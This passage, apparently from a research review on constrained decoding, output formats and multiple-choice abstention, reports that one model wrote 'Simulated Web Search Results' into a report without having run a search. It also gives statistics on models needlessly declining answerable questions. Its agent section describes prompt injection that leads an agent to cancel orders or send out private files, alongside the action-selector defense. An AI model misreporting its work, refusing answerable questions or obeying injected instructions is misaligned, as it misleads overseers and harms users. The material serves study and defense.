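Here c is the probability that the model, writing freely after t, would produce a valid output. In the example, c is 0.1 after A and 0.9 after C, which gives the correct products, 0.06 and 0.36. Ordinary masking in effect sets c to 1 for every token that could still lead to a valid output, however unlikely that is.

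Calculating c exactly would mean adding up the probabilities of all valid continuations, which is usually impossible. Park and colleagues' method, called ASAp, estimates it over repeated attempts. It starts with c = 1 everywhere, which is the same as using an ordinary mask. If its first output is AB, the mask removed 0.9 of the probability after A, so the program lowers c to 0.1 there. On the next attempt, A has a weight of 0.06 and C still has 0.4, so the program picks C 87% of the time. Once it has also written CD, it lowers c after C to 0.9, and from then on the proportions are exact.

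Two attempts are enough here only because the list has two entries. According to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025), ASAp can need thousands of outputs before it starts to converge. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried ASAp on a full grammar for SQL, the standard language for database queries, and it took about 84 minutes to produce a single output.

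Özgü and colleagues' own method, SHIM, estimates c in advance. For each grammar, it has the language model write 1,000 outputs freely and records which are valid. A small model then learns to predict validity from the next token and the parser's state. When the language model answers, the program multiplies the probability of each allowed token by this prediction. They tested SHIM with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on 14 grammars for logical formulas. The resulting probabilities were four to five times closer to the correct ones than with ordinary masking, at about the same speed. On four SQL queries the results were mixed, and ordinary masking came closest on one of them. *GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the language model itself with the mask on, rewarding it for complete outputs.

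The researchers measured how faithfully SHIM's output follows the model's own preferences, but not whether the output was correct. If the model prefers a wrong answer on the list, a correction of this kind will make it give that answer more reliably.

### Invented library features

Programming is a good test for masking because models often call functions or set parameters that a software library doesn't have. In *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods*, Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues (2026) built grammars automatically from the documentation inside Python libraries. Their mask restricted only the calls to those libraries. They compared three small open models with and without the mask on three sets of programming tasks, and ran the code against tests.

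| Tasks | Model | Invented features, free | Invented features, masked | Tests passed, free | Tests passed, masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DS-1000 | Gemma 2 2B | 10.4% | 12.6% | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| DS-1000 | Granite 3B | 10.4% | 6.7% | 8.9% | 6.5% |
| DS-1000 | Qwen3 8B | 6.7% | 6.6% | 34.2% | 29.9% |
| Odex | Gemma 2 2B | 5.4% | 4.8% | 23.5% | 20.8% |
| Odex | Granite 3B | 8.9% | 8.2% | 18.0% | 18.6% |
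| Odex | Qwen3 8B | 6.0% | 4.4% | 33.2% | 28.3% |
| BigCodeBench | Gemma 2 2B | 22.2% | 18.1% | 10.0% | 11.5% |
| BigCodeBench | Granite 3B | 18.4% | 21.2% | 16.0% | 12.7% |
| BigCodeBench | Qwen3 8B | 7.6% | 8.2% | 40.9% | 38.5% |

Invented features became less common in six of the nine comparisons, but the share of programs that passed their tests also fell in six. Qwen3 8B, the best of the three models, passed fewer tests on every set.

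This mask couldn't prevent every invented feature, as a complete one should, because it recognized a library call only by the library's name or usual abbreviation. If the program had imported a function such as `CountVectorizer` directly, the model could still give it a parameter that doesn't exist. The measure is also rough because it counts four types of error message that can have causes other than invented features. Many of the errors the researchers examined by hand came from unclear tasks or faulty tests.

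The grammar was too strict in other places. It treated `tf.int32`, a real data type in the TensorFlow library, as an error because the documentation used to build the grammar didn't define the name. A mask based on such a grammar prevents the model from writing some correct programs, which probably explains part of the drop in passed tests. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (2026) found that small models gain more from constraints than large ones do, but only when the constraints fit the programs the task calls for.

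In one of Miranda-Pena and colleagues' examples, the task was to draw a horizontal stem plot, a chart with a line from each point to an axis. Without the mask, the model set a parameter called `use_line_collection`, which the researchers class as imaginary. With the mask, it set three real parameters for line and marker style, but none of them makes the plot horizontal, so the answer was still wrong. A nonexistent parameter normally stops the program with an error message that names it. The masked version gives no such message, so the user has to notice that the chart points the wrong way.

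### Wrong calls to web services

*Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues, 2026) shows how often this happens in a larger experiment, in which models wrote JavaScript requests to Asana, Google Calendar, Google Sheets and Slack. Each of the 395 tasks required a particular endpoint, which is a web address combined with a method such as GET or POST. These services publish formal specifications of their endpoints, and the researchers translated them into masks automatically. Once the model had written the method, the mask allowed only addresses that accept that method. After the address, it allowed only that endpoint's parameters. The model couldn't close the request until it had included every required parameter.

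The mask had no gaps like those Miranda-Pena and colleagues ran into. It reduced the share of answers that used a fabricated endpoint from an average of 31% to zero for all 23 models. The average share of fully correct requests rose from 13% to 28%, although the 13% leaves out models that wrote no working code at all. When the researchers supplied the right endpoint and the model only had to fill in the rest, the share rose from 26% to 57%.

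The published figures for Code Llama 70B, the best open model in the first of these tests, show what replaced the fabricated endpoints.

| Endpoint in the model's answer | Free | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59% | 57% |
| Real but wrong | 14% | 24% |
| Fabricated | 27% | 0% |
| No working code | 0% | 19% |

The mask eliminated fabricated endpoints but didn't help this model find the right one. Real endpoints that were wrong for the task became more common, and so did code that didn't run. A request to a nonexistent endpoint fails immediately, but a request to the wrong real endpoint may change the wrong calendar entry without causing an error in the program that sent it.

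The mask still helped this model with the parameters. Fully correct requests rose from 30% to 50%, and requests with the right endpoint but some other mistake fell from 29% to 7%. Whether that makes up for the ten-percentage-point rise in calls to the wrong endpoint depends on whether those calls can do damage, such as deleting the wrong project, or are usually harmless, such as reading the wrong list of messages.

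Maninger and colleagues recommend constrained decoding unconditionally for this kind of task, which seems too strong. Among models that could write working code without the mask, masking lowered the share of answers that ran from 92% to 81%. On a second set of 28 tasks from real projects, it made 6 of the 23 models less accurate. The models tested were also fairly old, and a current model that rarely invents endpoints has less to gain.

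A mask also doesn't show the model what is on the list. The model generates the first token of an address without information about which addresses the program will allow later, so it can easily choose a token that leads only to unsuitable ones. Including the options in the prompt as well often helps. DeepSeek-Coder 33B got 17% of the requests right on its own, 24% with the documentation of five likely endpoints in the prompt, 46% with the mask, and 67% with both. But with the documentation, many models filled in optional parameters that the task didn't need. When the endpoint was already given, adding the documentation to the mask lowered average accuracy.

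In this experiment, masking slowed the model to between a quarter and a third of its normal speed, but the researchers used a simple prototype. Programs that prepare the masks in advance add almost no delay.

The program can preserve some of the warning signs that a mask would otherwise hide by recording how much probability the mask removes at each step. In the example with AB and CD, the mask removed 0.9 after A, a strong sign that the model was about to write something that isn't on the list. The program can send the cases with the largest amounts to a person. The threshold for doing so needs testing on real cases, since the mask may also remove a lot of probability when the model would only have worded the same answer differently.

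### Agents with a fixed menu

The same restriction can apply to actions. An agent is a language model that acts through other software, for example by sending email or changing files. Its main security problem is prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in a web page or message that the agent will read. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, June 2025) describes several defenses. In the strictest, the action-selector pattern, the model reads the user's request and picks an action from a fixed menu. A program then carries out the action and shows the result to the user, but never to the model.

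A shop's assistant, for instance, might only be able to show the status of the latest order, open the return form, open the password settings, or connect the customer to an employee. It can't issue a refund, whatever anyone writes to it, because that isn't one of its actions. An attacker also can't influence it through a product review or delivery note, because the model never reads them.

A menu alone doesn't provide the second protection, which comes from keeping results away from the model. If the menu also includes canceling an order and the model reads incoming email before it chooses, a malicious email could lead it to cancel, and the program would accept this as a valid action. Actions that are reasonable separately can also be harmful together if the agent can take several in a row. For example, an agent that can read files and send messages could send a private file to a stranger.

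Free text inside an action weakens the guarantee as well. If "send a message" lets the model write any address, the menu doesn't limit who receives the message. The builder can restrict these fields, for example by allowing only order numbers that belong to the customer. Even then, the assistant can misunderstand a request and open the return form for someone who wanted to know where their package was. The customer may also paste in text from an attacker. The model reads that text, but it can cause nothing worse than the most harmful action on the menu.

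The pattern rules out every task in which the next step depends on what the agent finds. The agent can't summarize an inbox, because it would have to read the messages, and it can't fix a bug by running a program and looking at the error. It also can't help with a request the builder didn't foresee, except by passing it to a person. A help desk or a voice-controlled lamp can work well within these limits, but a coding agent would be of little use if it never saw the output of its code.

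## What output restrictions cost in reasoning

A mask can lead a model to the wrong listed answer as it writes that answer, and restrictions may also interfere with the reasoning that comes before it. Models often work through a problem in writing, and a strict format may leave no room for that or make them do it inside a data record. Researchers have disagreed since 2024 about how much this harms reasoning, and about whether the harm comes from the mask or from the instruction to use the format.

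### The first results and the objection

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The reasoning tasks included GSM8K, which contains school math problems, and Last Letter, which asks for the last letters of four names, so that "Ian Peter Bernard Stephen" gives "nrdn". One classification task was to pick a patient's diagnosis from 49 diseases. The table compares answers in ordinary text with answers in JSON mode, a setting providers offer to make a model write valid JSON.

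| Model | Math problems, text | Math problems, JSON mode | Last Letter, text | Last Letter, JSON mode | Diagnosis, text | Diagnosis, JSON mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.6% | 29.9% | 56.7% | 1.8% | 44.1% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 47.8% | 65.4% | 0.7% | 41.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 74.7% | 65.4% | 70.1% | 7.6% | 12.0% | 22.6% |

JSON mode lowered every reasoning score and raised every diagnosis score. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helps with classification by narrowing the possible answers. They found that much of the drop on Last Letter occurred because GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before doing any reasoning. With a newer OpenAI feature that enforces a complete schema (a specification of the fields in a record), GPT-4o mini lost only about 3 points on the math problems and gained 3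 on Last Letter.

The best-known objection is Kurt's article *Say What You Mean*, written for .txt, a company that develops constrained-decoding software. The JSON-mode prompt for Last Letter included the instruction that Llama 3 "must use the tool", but it didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields. Kurt wrote a prompt that showed the format with a solved example, then ran the same model with and without a mask. The mask raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on the math problems, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter, and from 41% to 44% on the third reasoning task, tracking objects as people swap them.

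The objection to the prompts is convincing, but the evidence for a gain is weak. Last Letter has 150 test questions, so a difference of four percentage points is six answers. Kurt's mask also required exactly four capital letters, which gave the model information about the answer as well as a format.

Later tests with other models gave mixed results. *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs* (dylancastillo.co, 2024) reports lower scores for GPT-4o mini on some tasks and less clear results for Gemini 1.5 Flash. In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo (2025) compared 11 models and found that constraints often helped base models but hurt instruction-tuned ones on text generation. The instruction-tuned models' performance on classification stayed stable. In *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues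 (2026) found that GPT-4o's raw scores were sometimes higher and sometimes lower with structured output, but after a causal analysis they attributed no effect to the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

### The request and the mask

Restricting a model's output format usually involves both a prompt that asks for the format and a mask that enforces it. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured their effects separately in ten models, using competition math, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. Each model answered freely, then with a prompt asking for JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX, and then with the same kind of prompt plus a mask. The scoring accepted correct answers in malformed output, so a missing bracket didn't count as a reasoning error.

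For the six open models, requesting a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered accuracy by another 1.6. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and 36 of those showed it even without the mask. The table shows the average change in accuracy from free answers for some of the models.

| Model | Format requested | Format requested and enforced |
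|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

The last three are the newer commercial models in the test, and asking them for a format didn't lower their scores on average. Lee and colleagues can't tell why, because the companies don't publish their training methods. GPT-5.4 nano's large loss came from masks for formats other than JSON. With an XML mask, it often filled the answer field with a placeholder such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and mask, compared with 29.5% for GPT-5.4 nano. The newer model had probably learned to work with JSON masks but not with others.

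Asking for a format seems to make models skip or rearrange steps that they would otherwise have written out, which may be why they reason worse. In 71% of the comparisons, the formatted answer was shorter than the free one, and the models were most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one when the length changed a lot in either direction. The link between length changes and errors is only a correlation, though, and harder questions may cause both.

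*Inference for Reasoning Models* (November 2026) reports the reverse for three open models. The effect of asking for JSON ranged from a 5.7-point gain in accuracy to a 3.4-point loss. Adding the mask then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b, and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both find that the mask reduces Qwen3-8B's accuracy only slightly, and Lee and colleagues didn't test Llama 3.1 8B, which had the largest loss. Builders can't assume that either study's average applies to their model, so they have to test it with the request alone and then with the mask.

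### Small models

Output restrictions seem especially likely to harm reasoning in models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) gave three models with fewer than 2 billion parameters simple problems in arithmetic, logic and tracking objects. When the prompt asked for JSON, 61.5% of the outputs matched the schema and 19.7% contained the right answer. When a mask allowed only an answer field, the share matching the schema rose to 100%, but the share with the right answer fell to 11.0%.

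The loss is smaller for a program that can read only valid JSON. Many of the right answers in the first condition were in malformed JSON, so only 12.0% of outputs were both right and usable, compared with 11.0% under the mask. But the share of outputs that were well formed and wrong, which a format check can't catch, rose from 49.5% to 88.9%.

In a second test, Qwen2.5 1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries, and every entry was valid with or without the mask. The share of correct entries fell from 91.5% without the mask to 48.0% with it. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations. In one case, the user asked for a 30-minute meeting with Leo, and the model booked 180 minutes but got the date, time and topic right.

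SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, was an exception among the small models. It got more answers right under the mask because it did so badly with only the instruction.

### Why a mask alone shouldn't lower accuracy

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that the mask is harmless, provided everything else stays the same. Their proof starts after the model has finished reasoning. Let x be the prompt, R the reasoning, and Y\* the right answer, made up of the tokens s₁ to s_T. At step t, let Z_t be the combined probability of all the tokens that the mask allows after the tokens of Y\* written so far. The mask divides the probability of each allowed token by Z_t, so the probability of the whole answer becomes

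P_mask(Y\* | x, R) = P(Y\* | x, R) / Z\*, where Z\* = Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T

Each Z_t is a sum of probabilities from a single distribution, so neither it nor the product of all the Z_t can exceed 1. Dividing a probability by that product can't make it smaller, so the model is at least as likely to write the right answer with the mask as without it.

One of their examples from Last Letter shows where a gain can come from. For "Camilo Becky Eliza Rebecca", a model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a, then gave "oya" as its answer. Suppose the model writes "oy" with probability 0.9, then "a" with 0.9. At the next step it gives 0.5 to the second "a", 0.4 to ending the answer there, and 0.1 to other letters. Assume that after four letters it always stops. Writing freely, it gets "oyaa" with probability

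0.9 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.405

A mask that requires four letters removes nothing in the first two steps, so Z₁ and Z₂ are 1. In the third step, it prevents the answer from ending, so Z₃ is 0.6. The probability of the right answer rises to 0.405 / 0.6 = 0.675.

The proof assumes that the model has the same prompt and the same reasoning in both cases, so it doesn't cover a mask that is already active while the model reasons. It also assumes that the mask allows the right answer. If someone had set the rule to three letters by mistake, the probability of "oyaa" would fall from 0.405 to zero, however well the model had reasoned. The same happens when a list of codes omits the right one, so a mask has a break-even coverage too. With the numbers in this example, it is 0.405 / 0.675, or 60%.

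The mask produces a gain only if it also removes some probability along the way to the right answer. If the model already follows the format perfectly, Z\* is 1 and nothing changes.

The inequality holds even though masks cause distortion. In the earlier example with AB and CD, the mask made CD slightly more probable, as the proof requires, but it raised AB's probability far more. If CD is right, the model is more likely to produce it with the mask than in a single free attempt, but less likely than if it writes freely and tries again until the result is on the list.

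Ray's calendar test looks like a counterexample, because the schema allowed any positive number of minutes, including 30. This may be because the proof concerns one exact string, while a model can write the same calendar entry in many ways, with different spacing or field order. A checker may accept all of these versions when the mask allows only some. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 to one correct version, 0.1 to another, and 0.2 to wrong entries in the second style. If the mask allows only the second style, accuracy falls from 70% to 0.1 / 0.3, or 33%. Schall and de Melo similarly found that constraints pushed models away from their most likely phrasing toward wordings with lower probability.

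Nguyen and colleagues produced this effect deliberately in a small experiment. They prompted models to label film reviews "Positive" or "Negative", but used a mask that allowed only substitutes such as "Favorable" and "Disappointing". The accuracy of Qwen3.5-4B fell from 94.6% to 85.8%.

### Eleven models with matched prompts

In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models with up to 32 billion parameters, using the same prompt with and without the mask. One kind of mask enforced only the JSON format, and a stricter kind also enforced what the task reveals about the answer, such as its number of letters. The table shows results for Last Letter. In the first three columns of figures, the model reasoned in ordinary text and then wrote its answer in JSON. In the last column, it reasoned inside the JSON record, with the stricter mask on from the start.

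| Model | No mask | Mask for JSON | Mask for JSON and four letters | Reasoning inside JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% | 2.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.0% | 72.0% | 76.4% | 79.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87.6% | 87.6% | 92.8% | 88.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% | 93.3% |

Enforcing JSON made almost no difference to these models when they had already reasoned freely. The improvement came from the rule about letters. Where the model reasoned mattered far more for Llama 3, though Qwen3-8B did slightly better when it reasoned inside JSON.

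Some of the improvement comes only from fixing the answer's format. One model worked out the letters correctly but wrote "H E N E", which was scored as wrong until the mask removed the spaces. A few lines of ordinary code could do the same. Kurt showed how much formatting can affect scores by rescoring recorded answers from the original Last Letter experiment. A strict text pattern marked 35% of them correct, and a more flexible set of patterns marked 61% correct. The recovery of "oyaa" from "oya" is more interesting because the model had to supply the missing letter, which the program could not determine.

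Strict scoring also inflates the largest gains. When Gemma 2 reasoned inside JSON on the math problems, it scored 0% without a mask and 86.7% with one. The score without the mask was so low because only 0.2% of those outputs counted as readable. The scoring rejected valid JSON if the model put it in a code block or wrote an explanation above it, though many working systems would accept both.

Forcing the reasoning itself into a pattern gave mixed results. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" raised some scores slightly, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on AIME 2026, a competition math exam, from 62.2% to 55.6%. The proof does not apply here, since a mask on the reasoning may exclude the steps that lead to the right answer.

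### Reasoning first, then restricting the answer

Researchers on both sides recommend some form of letting the model reason before any restriction applies. The simplest is a record that puts a reasoning field before the answer field, with a mask to enforce this order. This avoids the mistake GPT-3.5 Turbo made, but the model still has to reason inside a JSON string.

A stronger version uses two calls. In the first, the model answers in ordinary text. In the second, it converts that answer to the required format, with a mask if necessary. Tam and colleagues found that this kept accuracy nearly the same as with unrestricted text for most models. Lee and colleagues found it significantly more accurate than a single formatted answer in 42 of 72 comparisons and less accurate in 2, with an average gain of 6.8 percentage points. It also roughly doubled the number of tokens.

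Part of that gain may have nothing to do with formatting. On the science questions, Qwen3-8B scored 7 points higher with the two-call method than when it answered freely. The second call included the question again, so the model could have corrected its first answer while reformatting it. A fair test would compare the two-call method with two calls that impose no format.

The same result is possible in one call, as *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposed in January. The program lets the model write freely until it produces a chosen trigger, such as the marker that ends its answer. The program then switches on the mask, and the model adds its final answer in the required form, with all its reasoning still in its context.

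In the October experiments, switching on the mask at the end added fewer than 15 tokens per answer, and the longer reasoning added more. On the math problems, Qwen3.5-9B used 184 tokens and got 91.9% right when it reasoned inside JSON. When it reasoned freely and then gave a restricted answer, it used 285 tokens and got 93.9% right. Using 55% more tokens to gain two percentage points may not be worth it for a cheap, high-volume task. Qwen3-8B went from 159 tokens to 188 and gained only half a point.

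Small models can gain more from room to reason. In Ray's trial of four small models, they answered 26.8% of problems correctly with a schema that held only the answer, 36.5% when the schema also had a field for reasoning, and 40.7% when the model reasoned first and a later step formatted the answer. The trial had only 20 problems of each type, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the size of the differences.

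Models with an extended reasoning mode already separate the two stages. Lee and colleagues found that turning this mode on nearly eliminated the loss on reasoning tasks, although accuracy still fell significantly in 11 of 72 comparisons. It didn't help with writing. Asking for LaTeX lowered the quality of essays and other texts even when a judge saw them without the markup, and extended reasoning sometimes made this loss larger.

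### A schema that stops a model from using its tools

A mask can also block a step the model needs to take before it answers. Many agents look up information by writing a tool call, which is short text that tells a program to run a search or query a database. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026) noticed that an agent at their company stopped making tool calls when its final report had to follow a JSON schema. In *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, they then tested six open models and GPT-5.4 mini on tasks that required a search, such as checking whether a company was legitimate.

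When the models had tools and no schema, they all called a tool in every run. With the schema switched on, the six open models never called one, while GPT-5.4 mini still did in every run. There were only five runs per condition, but a drop from 100% to 0% in all six open models is hard to attribute to chance.

The cause was traced in one of the two serving programs used. Qwen models begin a tool call with a marker that starts with an angle bracket, but a JSON record must start with a brace. The mask was active from the first token, so it set the marker's probability to zero. The condition from the proof fails here too, but the missing item is an action. A schema with one to three fields had the same effect as one with more than twenty. Neither instructions to use the tool nor further training on 6,000 examples made a difference, because the mask applies after the model has computed its probabilities.

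The reports still passed the format check, so a developer who monitored only whether the output was valid JSON would have missed the failures. GPT-OSS-20B tended to return empty lists. Qwen3.5-122B filled a field about a buyer's background with "Simulated Web Search Results", though it had not run a search. Some outputs contained a field correctly indicating that a search was needed, but no search followed.

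The fix was to let the model call its tools without a schema, then give it the results and switch the schema on for the final report. This restored tool calls to 100%, with five to eight per task, and every report was still valid. It adds a second round, in which the model rereads all the tool results. A mask that accepts either a tool call or a JSON record at the start would avoid the extra round, provided the serving software supports it.

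## When the right answer is not on the list

When a list omits the right code, the model's output is wrong but still passes every format check, as it does when a mask blocks a tool call. Builders therefore need to know how often models detect that no option fits, and how to let them report it.

### How a bad option gets a high score

Confidence scores may not reveal that the right answer is missing from the list. Suppose a program scores three disease codes by the probability that the model would write each one when generating freely. For one patient, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.08 and 0.03. For a second patient, whose disease isn't on the list, they are 0.0006, 0.00008 and 0.00003. To force a choice, the program divides each probability by the total of the three, which gives 85%, 11% and 4% for both patients.

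The listed codes had 71% of the model's probability in the first case and less than 0.1% in the second, but the division hides this difference. A program can store the listed codes' total probability as a warning sign, like the probability that a mask removes, but this rarely helps with option letters, which get nearly all the probability anyway.

### Two tests for one model

Atabuzzaman and colleagues, who measured length bias with photographs, also tested abstention in two ways. In the first test, they added "None of the above" to a list that included the right answer, which shows how often a model declines needlessly. In the second, they removed the right answer, making "None of the above" correct, which shows how often a model fails to decline when it should.

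Either test alone can mislead, because a model can do perfectly on the first by never declining and on the second by always declining. The difference between the two abstention rates is more useful. A model that declines 45% of the time when the answer is missing may look cautious, but if it also declines 40% of the time when the answer is there, removing the answer has raised its abstention rate by only five percentage points.

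A builder can run both tests on any cases with known answers by replacing the right candidate in the search results with another wrong one, so that the length of the list doesn't reveal the change. Someone also has to check that no acceptable answer remains. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the right answer to 100 medical exam questions with "None of the other answers", and a clinician confirmed that the replacement was correct for only 68 of them.

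### Knowing the answer and noticing that it is missing

*None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, March 2025) reports how 28 models answered questions from the MMLU exam. Their mean score was 0.738 on the original questions, 0.674 when "None of the above" replaced a wrong option, and 0.350 when it replaced the right one.

The small drop from 0.738 to 0.674 probably understates needless abstention, because the new option replaced a wrong answer and left a model that ignored it only three options to guess from. The drop to 0.350 is harder to dismiss. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 0.802 to 0.206, below the 0.25 expected from random guessing, so it must have been avoiding the option. DeepSeek-V3 did best, but still fell from 0.908 to 0.657. People have the same difficulty to some extent. Students' scores fell from 0.614 to 0.418 in an experiment that Tam and colleagues cite.

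Performance dropped least on math questions. A model can solve a math problem and then check whether its answer is listed. In a subject like business ethics, it has to compare the options with one another, and one will always look best.

Reasoning models also lost less accuracy in the medical test. On the 68 questions, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 92.6% to 83.8% and o3-mini from 95.6% to 79.4%, while Llama 3.3 70B, which isn't a reasoning model, fell from 80.9% to 42.6%. The sample is small, though, and DeepSeek-R1's drop was six answers.

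Some of these failures may occur because the model can't work out the right answer and so can't detect that it is missing. Kim and Jung (2026), in *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, therefore also looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly in every run with the full list. They used 1,118 math questions with ten options each and removed the right option. The prompt told the models to reply "ABSTAIN" if no listed option was valid, and it gave the scoring as 4 points for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining.

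| Model | Correct with the full list | Wrong pick after removal, all questions | Wrong pick after removal, reliably solved questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.2% | 9.9% | 9.1% |
| GPT-5 | 98.3% | 11.6% | 10.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 97.5% | 14.4% | 12.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.7% | 20.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 78.1% | 52.2% | 45.5% |

The last two columns are close together, so lack of knowledge explains few of these errors. Claude Sonnet 5 still picked a wrong number about one time in five on problems it could solve. Models may also make this error less often in math than in other subjects. On a smaller set of questions from many fields, GPT-5 mini picked a wrong option for 42.2% of those it had reliably solved.

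Models are less likely to reject all the options when the wrong ones resemble the right one. In Atabuzzaman and colleagues' test with bird photographs, all the options described similar species. With the right description removed and no species names given, InternVL 2.5 8B chose "None of the above" 17.7% of the time, and Qwen2.5-VL 7B only 3.2%. When the wrong options came from unrelated subjects, both models rejected all the options almost every time. This is a problem for systems that search for their candidates. If the retriever misses the right code, it returns similar ones, which models find hardest to reject.

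When the photographs were blurred but the right description was still on the list, InternVL declined to choose a description 85% to 97% of the time, while Qwen declined 5% to 10% of the time. Declining was reasonable for InternVL, since without the extra option it got only about 32% of the blurred birds right when the descriptions were equally long, and guessing would get 25%.

### The newest models

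In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested eight more recent models in October 2026, all at high reasoning effort, on 194 questions based on findings in Arctic research papers. Each question had four possible answers and the option "I abstain from answering". One of the four answers was correct in the first condition, and another wrong answer replaced it in the second. The table shows four of the models. The split between correct and wrong answers in the first condition is approximate because it is calculated from the published metrics.

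| Model | Right answer listed: correct | Right answer listed: wrong | Right answer listed: declined | Right answer removed: wrong | Right answer removed: declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 34% | 3% | 63% | 26% | 74% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 19% | 36% | 53% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 56% | 38% | 6% | 90% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 58% | 42% | 0% | 98% | 2% |

The models differ far more in how often they abstain than in how much removing the right answer changes that rate. Across all eight models, removing it raised abstention by an average of only 5.05 percentage points. The increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1, at about 11 points each.

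Astra's results show why one test isn't enough. When the right answer was on the list, more than nine in ten of its answers were correct, so it seems to have declined mostly when it didn't know. But with the right answer removed, it still answered 26% of the time, always wrongly. If it declined the same questions as before, it switched to a wrong option on about two thirds of the questions it had answered correctly.

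These figures call for some caution, partly because models wrote and checked the questions and no Arctic scientist reviewed them. A model may also choose "I abstain from answering" either because it doesn't know the answer or because it sees that the answer isn't listed. A model that doesn't know has the same reason to abstain in both conditions, which limits how far the abstention rate can rise.

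### When the extra option causes the abstention

A reject option can also lead a model to decline questions it can answer. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models logic puzzles in which each conclusion was either true or false. When they added "Unknown" as a third option, accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 23.2% on one of the two sets of puzzles.

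The wording of the third option hardly mattered. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with unrelated words such as "Triangular" and "Cerulean", the models chose these almost as often. One model wrote that it would "go with 'Cerulean' as a placeholder for uncertainty". The researchers then removed the third option and repeated the questions on which the models had abstained. The models got about 66% right, and the researchers conclude that the models had abstained because of a bias, not because they were unable to answer.

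That conclusion is too strong for most of these questions, because guessing between true and false gets half of them right. If the models could solve a share k and guessed the rest, then

k + (1 − k) / 2 = 0.66

which gives k = 0.32. By this estimate, about a third of the abstentions were needless, and the models had good reason to be unsure about the others. A check of the written reasoning gives a similar figure. A separate model judged that the reasoning had reached the right conclusion in 40.6% of the cases where the final answer was "Unknown".

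On ordinary exam questions with four options, adding "Unknown" had little effect. Both puzzle collections also contain undetermined conclusions, which the researchers left out of this test, so "Unknown" is a more natural answer to those puzzles than to a medical exam question. A builder therefore has more reason to watch for needless abstention when adding a reject option to a yes/no question than when adding one to a longer list.

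### Reject options and more informative categories

Models make fewer wrong picks when the list includes an option such as "none of these". In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) took groups of five reading questions about the same passage, combined each group's options into one list, and deleted the right answers to two of the five questions. The instructions allowed the models to answer "none", but the list didn't include it. For comparison, they asked the same questions one at a time, with "none of these" among the options.

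| Model | Wrong pick, "none" only in the instructions | Wrong pick, "none" printed | Needless abstention, "none" only in the instructions | Needless abstention, "none" printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 16.7% | 10.3% | 20.3% | 18.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 69.8% | 24.2% | 4.6% | 16.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2% | 55.3% | 2.1% | 8.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.3% | 52.2% | 0.0% | 10.9% |

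Wrong picks became less common for all eleven models in the study, and needless abstention became more common for all but the strongest, Gemini 3.8 Flash. These changes can't be attributed entirely to the printed option, because the two formats also differ in list length and in the number of questions the model answers at once. The models also ran with little or no extended reasoning.

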